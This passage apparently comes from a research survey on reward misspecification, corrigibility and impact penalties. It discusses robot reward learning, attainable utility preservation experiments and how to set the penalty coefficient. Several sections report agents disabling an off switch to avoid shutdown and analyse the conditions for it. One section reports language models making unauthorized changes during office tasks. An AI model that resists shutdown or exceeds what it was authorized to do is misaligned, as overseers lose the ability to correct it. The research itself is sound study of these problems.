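The 2020 paper tested the joint update on demonstrations from 12 people. They guided the arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot always considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

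When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two people came too close to the laptop, so the most likely β for all 12 demonstrations together was only about 1, compared with about 100 for a good single demonstration. The robot still identified the right feature.

The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β, as intended.

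The robot missed the error in one demonstration when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths ignored the laptop and still gave low confidence. Confidence also stayed low when the robot used all 12 demonstrations, although it still rated the laptop hypothesis somewhat more likely than the others. The variety of the paths prevented a confident mistake, but a household with one person and one habitual route might not provide that variety.

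The robot made the opposite mistake when people tried to keep the cup near the table: it had low confidence in a feature it did know. Its formula adds up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot was unsure what a person wanted after a single demonstration, but it identified the right feature from all 12 together.

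To study pushes, the researchers asked another 12 people to each intervene once as the arm carried a cup along a fixed path, changing the cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. They then removed features from the robot's model and recalculated β for the same pushes. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

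The difference is reliable but small. The F value implies a partial eta squared of about 0.02, so the presence of the feature accounts for about 2% of the variation left after the other factors in the analysis. A single push is therefore weak evidence about whether a feature is missing. Pushes aimed at a missing feature also changed the known features considerably, so a robot that learned from all of them would often have learned the wrong thing.

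### The user study

A third group of 12 people, six women and six men aged 18 to 30, corrected the arm in person while it was learning. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot. Each person worked with two versions of the robot without knowing how they differed. One always applied the full standard update, and the other estimated β first.

In two of the four tasks, the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the arm's default path and the path to teach it. When the feature was missing, participants also had to correct any unwanted changes that the robot's learning caused.

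The researchers measured regret, defined as the difference in features between the desired path and the path the arm took. They also measured the total distance the robot's weights moved during learning, which is greater when the robot learns wrong lessons and then unlearns them.

| Measure | Feature missing: effect of estimating β | Feature present: effect of estimating β |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
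| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Across all four tasks, the F values imply a partial eta squared of about 0.04 for the method's effect on regret and 0.29 for its effect on the distance travelled. So estimating β made learning much steadier but brought the arm only a little closer to the desired path.

The participants' answers fit this pattern. They reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). The printed degrees of freedom would give a p-value of about 0.02, still below 0.05. But they did not find this robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). A robot without a feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold the cup upright, even if it responds sensibly to the pushes.

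These user-study results date from 2018, and the 2020 paper repeats them and adds the demonstrations.

### When misspecification looks like noise

A robot with a rich hypothesis space can nearly always find a hypothesis that fits a person's input fairly well, and it will then treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. Bobu and colleagues regard this limit as fundamental. More varied input helps, because one wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of it.

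The formula for pushes shows how quickly this can happen. A seven-jointed arm can move in seven independent directions. If the robot has three independent features, a push in a random direction wastes four sevenths of its squared effort on average, at least for small pushes. With six features it wastes one seventh. With seven it wastes nothing, so the estimated β would be infinite for every push, whatever the person meant. Extra features also disable Milli and colleagues' test on first orders. Bobu and colleagues avoid the extreme case by estimating β for each feature separately, but each additional feature is still another chance for an accidental match.

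The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. Bobu and colleagues interpret low β as a problem with the robot's features, but the calculation is also consistent with a clumsy person. In the off-switch game, a robot that expects more human mistakes has less reason to wait for the human. A robot that took low β as a sign of clumsiness could therefore become less willing to defer when its own features were inadequate.

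### Learning less from a correction is not obeying it

A robot that learns nothing from a person's push hasn't deferred to her. Once she lets go, the arm returns to its original path and carries the next cup just as high above the table. Ignoring the push keeps the robot from making a new mistake about the laptop, but it still makes the old one about the table.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might ignore corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. That may be acceptable when the user is correcting the height of a cup by a few centimetres, but it could be disastrous when she is pushing the arm away from a child and the robot has no feature for children.

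They also suggest that it would be safer for a robot working jointly with a person to stop and ask for clarification when the most likely β is below a threshold under every hypothesis. Milli and colleagues' robot responds to a poor fit by obeying every later order. So a robot with the same evidence of a missing feature can ignore people, question them or obey them, depending on what the designer chooses. Estimating β makes the error easier to notice, but people can correct the robot only if it is designed to question or obey them.

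### Asking for the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β indicates that the robot can't explain a push, so it asks the person for *feature traces*. To teach it about a laptop, she starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

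Along each trace, the feature should fall steadily from about 1 to about 0, so for any two positions on a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. Ten traces of 39 positions each provide 7,410 such comparisons. Another 90 comparisons treat all the starting points as equal in value, and likewise all the end points. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push and updates the weight as usual. It can now learn the right lesson from a push it could not make sense of before.

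In three tasks with one missing feature each, this method learned rewards closer to the true ones than a neural network trained on complete demonstrations did. Another 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented a study with the real arm. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. But Bobu and colleagues had told them which features to teach, and did not test whether people could identify the feature behind their own push. They note that someone might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

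The teaching also takes effort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), which extended the method, has people teach each feature separately before they teach the reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared the method with a learner that needs no separate feature lessons. That learner did better when one or more features were missing, even though the person had to give the method ten traces for each missing feature.

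Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found a case that feature traces can't resolve when only the arm moves. A cup stood next to a laptop, and the arm needed to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from one object also moved it away from the other, so none of the models they tested could identify which to avoid. The researchers then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop. With these traces, one of their models learned roughly the right feature, while the 2020 method still failed. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

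Demonstrations can also fail to teach the robot anything about a feature that is on its list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which may mean that the person didn't care about them or was busy with something else. It names such a feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, these requests raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while requests without an explanation lowered it by 0.018. The robot can ask about the laptop only because someone has already put it on the list, so this method doesn't help with a missing feature.

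### From pushes to sentences

Newer systems often use language to find the missing feature. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with spoken explanations, because a push meant to slow a vehicle can also shift it sideways. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024) describes ALGAE, which uses a language model to detect that features are missing from demonstrations and to define new ones without further human input.

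FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), starts from a sentence such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It may then broaden "laptop" to "electronics" and remove features it classifies as irrelevant. The robot still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

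The researchers tested FLEX in seven kinds of simulated navigation problem, scored from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. FLEX and a version of ALGAE that also received the sentence both scored 1.00 when the robot needed only a new feature. When it also needed to broaden one feature and remove another, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. In a separate study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047).

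FLEX replaces the estimate of β with a language model's yes-or-no judgment about whether the current features are sufficient. If the model wrongly answers yes, the feature stays missing and the robot has no measure of how poorly it understood the person. Removing features is also risky because one that looks irrelevant now may matter later. The system also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones. Most language models would predict that a laptop needs protection from coffee, but they have less reason to predict that a family treasures a chipped mug.

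### An open-ended set of goals

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to the assistance game itself. It defines *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, in which a changing set of goals written in ordinary language replaces the fixed reward parameter. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies.

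Unlike the robot in an ordinary assistance game, the agent can add a goal that was missing at the start. Exact inference over every possible sentence is intractable, so Ma and colleagues use an approximation called GOOD, which builds on *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024). After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and the agent acts on those that win often enough. Ma and colleagues do not claim that this process converges to the right goals. If a conversation exceeds the language model's context limit, the agent clears its list of goals and infers them again.

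In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that kept no explicit list of goals, at a slightly higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring. But in a smaller check, human ratings generally put the methods in the same order.

A separate test used 30 multiple-choice questions to measure how much accuracy depends on having the right goal among the candidates. When the researchers supplied 20 candidates, including several wordings of the correct answer, pairwise comparison picked a correct one every time. When a language model generated ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that any was correct, accuracy fell to 33%. A model that answered directly, without listing candidates, scored 37%. An open-ended hypothesis space makes it possible to add the true goal later, but in this test the agent seldom found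 it by itself.

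## Attainable utility preservation in grid worlds and SafeLife

An agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't have to find the missing goal, and its designer can generate the auxiliary goals at random. In experiments from 2019 and 2020, AUP often stopped agents from doing damage that their reward function ignored, even though no auxiliary goal described the damage.

Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designer specifies a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designer corrects the reward for the next round. A mistake then affects only one round, unless the agent has done something irreversible. For example, the designer can call a robot back from the wrong room but can't restore a vase it has broken. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the true reward in the early rounds, as long as it keeps that reward achievable.

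### Why random goals might protect the true reward

Attainable utility preservation assumes that most goals depend on the same things. Paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with every goal that needs what the equipment makes. If an action changes how well the agent can achieve many goals, it probably also changes how well the agent can achieve the true reward. A random sample of goals can therefore reveal the damage even if the true reward is not in the sample.

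Suppose a room has 20 possible arrangements, and the vase is intact in ten of them. While the vase is intact, a robot can quickly reach any arrangement and keep it indefinitely. Each random goal gives every arrangement its own score between 0 and 1, and a robot pursuing that goal would choose the highest-scoring arrangement. For half of all random goals, the vase is intact in that arrangement, so breaking the vase puts the arrangement out of reach. With five random goals, there is a 97% chance that breaking the vase does this for at least one of them.

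Breaking the vase lowers the goals' attainable value by about 4.5%, because the best of 20 random scores averages 0.952 and the best of ten averages 0.909. With λ = 0.67, the resulting penalty is only 0.03. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing its task and has a discount factor of 0.996, a two-step detour reduces its return by 0.008. This is less than the penalty, so the robot goes round the vase.

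This protection weakens as the number of arrangements grows. If there are 1,000 arrangements and the vase is intact in 500, breaking it still rules out the best arrangement for half the goals, but the best remaining one is nearly as good. The penalty falls to 0.0007, and the robot takes the shortcut. Goals that score every arrangement independently therefore give little protection in a large world, at least if the robot can get everywhere quickly.

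Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved that reversible changes can't matter much to any goal. Let V_R(s) be the most reward the agent could collect from state s under reward function R. If the agent can certainly get from s to s′ in k₁ steps and back in k₂ steps, then for every R that scores states between 0 and 1,

$$\big|V_R(s)-V_R(s')\big| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

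With a discount factor γ of 0.97, an action that the agent can undo in four steps changes the attainable value of any goal by at most 3.8, while an irreversible action can change it by up to 33. AUP therefore penalizes moving a crate and putting it back only slightly. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so whether breaking a particular vase noticeably affects a random goal depends on the world and has to be tested.

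### Five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, each designed around one side effect. At every step, the agent could move in one of four directions or do nothing.

| World | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal square past a crate | Pushing the crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | Reach a goal square | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
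| Correction | Reach a goal square | Disabling the off switch |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt afterwards |
| Interference | Reach a goal square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score without showing it the deduction. This hidden score served as the true reward. An agent that completed the task therefore scored 1 without the side effect and −1 with it. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is 0.

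By default, λ was 0.67, the discount factor was 0.996, and each trial used 30 new auxiliary goals that gave every state a random score between 0 and 1. The *model-free* agent had no model of the world and learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. It compared the effect of each action with the effect of waiting one step. The *planning* agent used the same learned values, had a perfect model of the world, and looked nine steps ahead.

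The main rival was *relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed at DeepMind. It penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state, and the sum runs over the set 𝒮 of all states. The function R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls with each step needed to reach y, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. The penalty is roughly what AUP's penalty would be if it used one auxiliary goal for each state and ignored any gains.

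The researchers also compared three baselines: the *starting state*, *inaction* throughout the episode, and AUP's usual *stepwise inaction*, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing now, given its past actions.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
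| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Offset and Interference test whether a penalty creates new problems. The agent without a penalty passed both because it had no reason to touch the rescued vase or the pallet. In Offset, the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. An inaction baseline therefore keeps penalizing the agent for the intact vase after the rescue, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. In Interference, an agent with a starting-state baseline treats the pallet's normal movement as a change to prevent.

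Five auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects, although Turner and colleagues had expected that, if goals were unrelated, a designer would need to generate an enormous number before one happened to do so. The discount factor also mattered. When it was low, the auxiliary goals depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement was heavily penalized. When it was too close to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the goals' values. The best setting in Options was about 0.996.

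### What the comparison with relative reachability establishes

AUP does better than relative reachability in the table, but the two methods differed in more than their auxiliary goals. Relative reachability used an inaction baseline and counted only decreases, and each choice also made AUP fail a world. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on both gains and losses. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the table without the relative reachability row and states without qualification that the method would pass with those changes.

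The practical difference is the amount of computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means about a million pairs in a world with 1,000 states. AUP learns one set of values for each auxiliary goal, and the designer chooses how many goals to use.

In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with their own code. In one world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it took the dish off the belt. When either measure used a starting-state baseline, the agent removed the dish, because being eaten would change the sushi irreversibly. With a stepwise baseline, the agent left the dish on the belt under both measures, and it also rescued a vase without putting it back and kept a crate out of a corner.

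These experiments gave an outside check on AUP's design, but under favourable conditions. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a flaw in the stepwise baseline. If a car is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. A better default would be to keep following the road, but the designer would then have to define a sensible default for every task.

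### Why the agent accepts shutdown

Correction is the most important of the five worlds for comparing AUP with reward uncertainty. The agent starts near an off switch that will shut it down after two steps unless the agent disables it. The reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for accepting shutdown, so the specified reward favours disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues explain the result with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, this goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch. The model-free agent compares that with the value of waiting one step, which is 249 because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, and with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.003.

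AUP also penalizes reaching the goal square. Doing so ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the fraction in the AUP formula is 1 and the penalty is 0.67. The task is still worth 0.33 after the penalty, so the model-free agent disables the switch and collects its reward.

The planning agent compares two longer futures. In one, it disables the switch and then waits. In the other, it only waits, and the switch shuts it down. The auxiliary goal is worth nothing once the agent is off, so disabling the switch changes the goal's value by about 250 rather than 1. The penalty is now roughly 0.67. Ignoring discounting, disabling the switch and finishing the task would earn 1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34, so the agent lets the shutdown happen. By the same arithmetic, it would disable the switch if λ were below about one half.

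An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch has a similar effect on almost every random goal. The result therefore doesn't depend on a goal that rewards staying on. A penalty on decreases alone fails here for the same reason it wouldn't stop a robot from hiding to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in their own version of the off-switch world. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. With a starting-state baseline, Turner's agent disabled the switch but Krakovna's agents did not, probably because disabling it was irreversible. The difference between the two kinds of penalty did not appear in another world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the outcome depends on how the programmers represent shutdown.

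Turner and colleagues contrast their agent with Carey's faulty robot because AUP doesn't depend on a correct formula for human preferences. In the Correction grid world, their agent accepts shutdown even though its specified reward is wrong about shutdown. This is good evidence that an impact penalty can keep an agent correctable when the designer has left out part of the true reward.

The penalty deters the agent from disabling its off-switch only if the agent foresees being shut down. In Correction, it knows that the switch will turn it off within two steps, but the switch on a household robot might go unused for months. If the robot sees only a 1% chance that someone will use the switch during the period it looks ahead, waiting preserves 99% of the auxiliary goals' value. Disabling the switch then changes that value by only 1%. The penalty is about 0.007, small enough that the robot could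 disable the switch long before anyone tried to use it.

The agent avoids changing what would have happened if it had waited, which in this world is a shutdown. It isn't following an order, and it would give no special weight to an order to carry the box to another room. Penalizing gains has another drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, because many useful changes also increase what an agent can do.

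### From dozens of states to billions

Each grid world had dozens of states, predictable rules and one obvious side effect. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested whether AUP works in larger worlds with SafeLife, a benchmark by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It scores agents on both the reward they collect and the side effects they cause.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread into large, chaotic changes. In SafeLife, an agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. No cells are born or die in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past.

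The SafeLife levels contain fragile green patterns that the reward function ignores. The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never interfered. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

In SafeLife, the researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an *autoencoder* on what it saw. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. This one compressed each screen into a single number, which served as the score for the only auxiliary goal. SafeLife has billions of states, so giving each one a random score, as in the grid worlds, would have created goals that were far too hard to learn.

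The agent spent the next million steps learning how its actions affected that goal. For the final 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version does not divide the penalty by the auxiliary goals' total value, so these λ values aren't comparable with the 0.67 in the grid worlds.

The main comparison was with an agent trained only on the task reward, using the same standard learning algorithm, PPO. In three of the four tasks, the agents built grey patterns in marked areas, and in the fourth they removed red cells.

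| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in every task and clearly earned less reward than the unpenalized agent in only one. In that task, its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for the unpenalized agent. In the task with random yellow cells, its episodes were a third shorter than the unpenalized agent's.

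A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from the start of the level led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually none in the last task, where yellow cells kept changing by themselves. The simpler penalty's good results in the static tasks are partly due to the scoring, which counted disturbed green cells and so closely resembled the penalty itself. AUP let the agent move a crate and put it back with little penalty.

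### How random the auxiliary goal was

The autoencoder learned the auxiliary goal from images of the levels, although Turner and colleagues describe the goal as randomly generated. The number that best helps to reconstruct a screen should reflect something that varies widely between screens. Nobody trained the autoencoder specifically to track green patterns, but it still incorporated more information about the world than the random scores in the grid worlds did.

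A second version of AUP is a better test of an arbitrary goal. It shrank each screen and multiplied the pixels by random weights to produce one number, without an autoencoder. This *random projection* did little in most tasks. In the red-cell removal task, it caused as many side effects as the unpenalized agent. It earned less reward and caused more side effects than the autoencoder version in the first task, and was slightly worse on both measures in the third.

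In the task with random yellow cells, it matched the autoencoder version's reward and removed 48% of the unpenalized agent's side effects, although the same account also contains a statement that it did extremely poorly there. The researchers concluded that AUP works to varying extents for many uninformative goals. Their results better support the narrower claim that one goal learned from the surroundings can be enough.

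In the grid worlds, adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects without hurting performance. In SafeLife, the researchers tried one, two, four and eight goals, and performance was poor with four and eight. They said this surprised them and that they would need to understand the learned values better.

Their description of the test suggests a partial explanation. When the autoencoder produces only one number, every auxiliary goal is that number or a multiple of it, so adding goals only adds more learned estimates of nearly the same thing. This could explain why the extra goals didn't help, but not why they did harm.

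Making the autoencoder produce more numbers usually increased the side effects. The goals built from those numbers were harder to learn, and a penalty based on poorly learned values may discourage the wrong actions. The two papers' results therefore support different advice about auxiliary goals. In the small worlds, a designer should add more until the side effects stop, but in SafeLife a single simple goal worked best.

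### How far the SafeLife results reach

The size of the improvement varied considerably. In the main comparison, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent in the first task. In a second set of runs on the same task, using three sets of generated levels, the default version of AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalized agent and earned 98% of its reward. Turner's post on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* also reports large differences between sets of levels but does not establish how often AUP does badly on an unlucky set.

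In the main comparison, each set contained eight levels, and the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Even the worst AUP setting the researchers tried caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent at every number of levels, including when each episode used a new level.

The AUP agent learned faster once the penalty was in place, so the researchers suspect that the penalty acted as a training aid. The agent's higher reward in two tasks may therefore have little to do with caution.

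The penalty also can't prevent side effects while the agent is still learning it. A SafeLife agent can act at random for 100,000 steps because breaking a pattern harms nobody. A household robot that learned the same way would break the vase long before the penalty gave it a reason not to. The designer would need a simulator, or auxiliary goals that the robot had already learned safely somewhere else.

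One NeurIPS reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) called the work groundbreaking but considered it a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation, and asked for a comparison with reachability penalties. Other reviewers noted that some of the results overlapped heavily and that realistic settings may not have a clear action for doing nothing.

SafeLife also didn't test whether an agent would accept shutdown, the behaviour that made Correction important. Its levels have no off switch, and the AUP agent there compared each action with waiting for just one step, the same comparison that led the model-free agent to disable its switch. The planning agent that accepted shutdown had a perfect model of a tiny world. The 2020 results therefore show that AUP can limit damage in a large world, but they are no evidence that an agent there would accept shutdown.

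### Few later tests

Few later studies have repeated the original tests, and most newer work only uses the idea. In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested the central claim more directly in Options and Damage. They let an AUP agent and an unpenalized agent act for ten steps, then scored how well each could still pursue true rewards that neither had seen, including a set of 1,000 randomly generated ones. They thought the results supported their formal account of side effects, but the worlds were the same small ones as before.

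*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps AUP's stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes in value. A penalty of this kind failed to protect the off switch in Correction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of AUP as one of five separate objectives in a theoretical design. Deference and off-switch access have their own objectives, so the design doesn't rely on the impact penalty to secure them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from chosen evaluators.

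Low impact still has no agreed definition. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) describes several alternatives, including one based on how much the news that an AI had been switched on would reveal about the future of the world. In a post written after the SafeLife experiments, Turner was excited that AUP had scaled up but somewhat pessimistic about using impact penalties directly on artificial general intelligence.

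Side effects remain common in agents far more capable than those in SafeLife. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the requested goal. The risk was highest when requests were ambiguous, but unauthorized changes also occurred in 8.4% of runs on tasks with clear instructions and a built-in trap.

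## Setting the penalty coefficient

Every agent in the AUP experiments needed a value for the penalty coefficient λ. A designer who may have forgotten to account for the vase has to choose λ without a hidden score to guide the choice.

### What λ stands for

Turner and colleagues loosely suggest that λ expresses the designer's doubt about the specified reward. If so, λ should be higher for a hastily written reward than for a well-tested one. Lindner and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms, with the penalty encoding prior knowledge and λ controlling how far the agent may depart from that knowledge.

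Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself determine the penalty coefficient. Turner and colleagues derived a value for it, p/(1 − p), from an assistance game, but this value measures how soon a correction will come, not how wrong the reward is.

λ can also be a price. Suppose the designer wants the agent to earn as much as possible while keeping its total impact below some limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ then acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the price per unit of impact at which an agent that is free to exceed the limit chooses to stay within it.

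Finally, λ converts the penalty's units into the reward's. If the reward counts boxes delivered and the penalty counts kilograms of waste, λ is a number of boxes per kilogram. AUP divides out the units of its auxiliary rewards, but not those of the specified reward. Turner and colleagues proved that if a designer multiplies the specified reward by a positive number, λ must be multiplied by the same number to leave the agent's best policy unchanged. A designer who raises the reward for each box from 1 to 10 without changing λ has in effect cut λ to a tenth. λ therefore can't be read as a measure of doubt about the reward unless the reward's scale is known, and a value that suited one task may be far too high or too low for the next.

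### A narrow range between inaction and harm

Suppose a robot has three possible actions, and the penalty registers the harm in one of them.

| Action | Specified reward | Penalty before multiplying by λ | The robot chooses it when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Above 2.14 |
| Careful | 3 | 1.4 | Between 1.94 and 2.14 |
| Harmful | 10 | 5 | Below 1.94 |

The careful action beats doing nothing if 3 − 1.4λ > 0, or λ < 2.14. The harmful action beats the careful one if 10 − 5λ > 3 − 1.4λ, or λ < 1.94. The agent therefore chooses the careful action only when λ is between 1.94 and 2.14, and the designer has to set λ within this range without knowing where it is.

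If the careful action is truly worth 3 to the family and the harmful one is worth −100, the family gains 3 when λ is 1.95 and loses 100 when it is 1.94. That loss does not depend on how large the error in λ is. If λ is too high instead, the family only misses out on the gain of 3.

The width of the range depends on how the two actions' penalties and rewards compare. If the harmful action has k times the careful one's penalty and m times its reward, the top of the range is (k − 1)/(m − 1) times the bottom. Here k is 3.57 and m is 3.33, so the top is only 1.1 times the bottom. If the penalty for the harmful action were 14 instead of 5, the range would run from 0.56 to 2.14, and a rough estimate of λ would be enough. If the harmful action earned 11 instead of 10, no value of λ would make the robot choose the careful action. It would take the harmful action when λ was below 2.2 and do nothing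 when λ was above that.

A direct limit on the penalty is easier to set in this example. With any limit from 1.4 up to just under 5, the robot takes the careful action, even if the harmful one earns 11. But once the penalty is below the limit, the robot has no reason to reduce it further. With a limit of 4, it would accept a penalty of 3.9 instead of 1.4 to raise its reward from 3 to 3.01.

The designer can also cap the reward. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) recommend a bounded reward whose maximum is fairly easy to approach, so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain. With a cap of 4, the robot in the example is careful whenever λ is between 0.28 and 2.14. To set the cap, the designer needs to know roughly how much reward a harmless robot can earn, which is often easier to estimate than λ.

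### Starting high and reducing

Too high a λ only makes the agent useless, so the obvious way to set it is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. After their grid-world experiments, Turner and colleagues suggested that this seemed possible and would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that wasn't cautious enough.

Suppose the designer of the three-action robot starts λ at 3.2 and lowers it in steps of 0.5. The robot does nothing at 3.2, 2.7 and 2.2, then takes the harmful action at 1.7. Because the first three results are identical, the designer cannot tell from them that the next step is too large.

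Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer might spend a million steps lowering λ while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range in the next step. Lindner and colleagues add that any fixed step size may be too large, and that other common ways of tuning λ have the same problem.

Reducing λ in smaller steps helps, and cutting it by a fixed percentage helps more, because the safe range scales with the units of the reward. In the example, a designer who cuts λ by less than 9% each time can't skip over the safe range, whatever the units. If λ starts at 3.2 and each cut is 5%, the robot becomes careful at the eighth cut. But finding the 9% limit requires knowing the rewards and penalties of all three actions, and a designer who knew those could calculate λ directly.

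The designer also has to notice when to stop. *Low impact agency* accepts the procedure in principle but doubts that people can tell whether they have left the safe range. The harmful action earns more than three times as much specified reward as the careful one, so a designer who watches only that number would think it was a great success. Unless the robot is in a simulator, even a designer who recognises the harm does so only after it has happened.

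Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection is that the safe range may not exist. If people can see that a powerful AI has done something, the news may spread and affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Every action then carries a large penalty, however careful it is. In the three-action example, adding 0.15 to the penalties for both the careful and harmful actions is enough to make the robot go directly from doing nothing to doing harm as λ falls.

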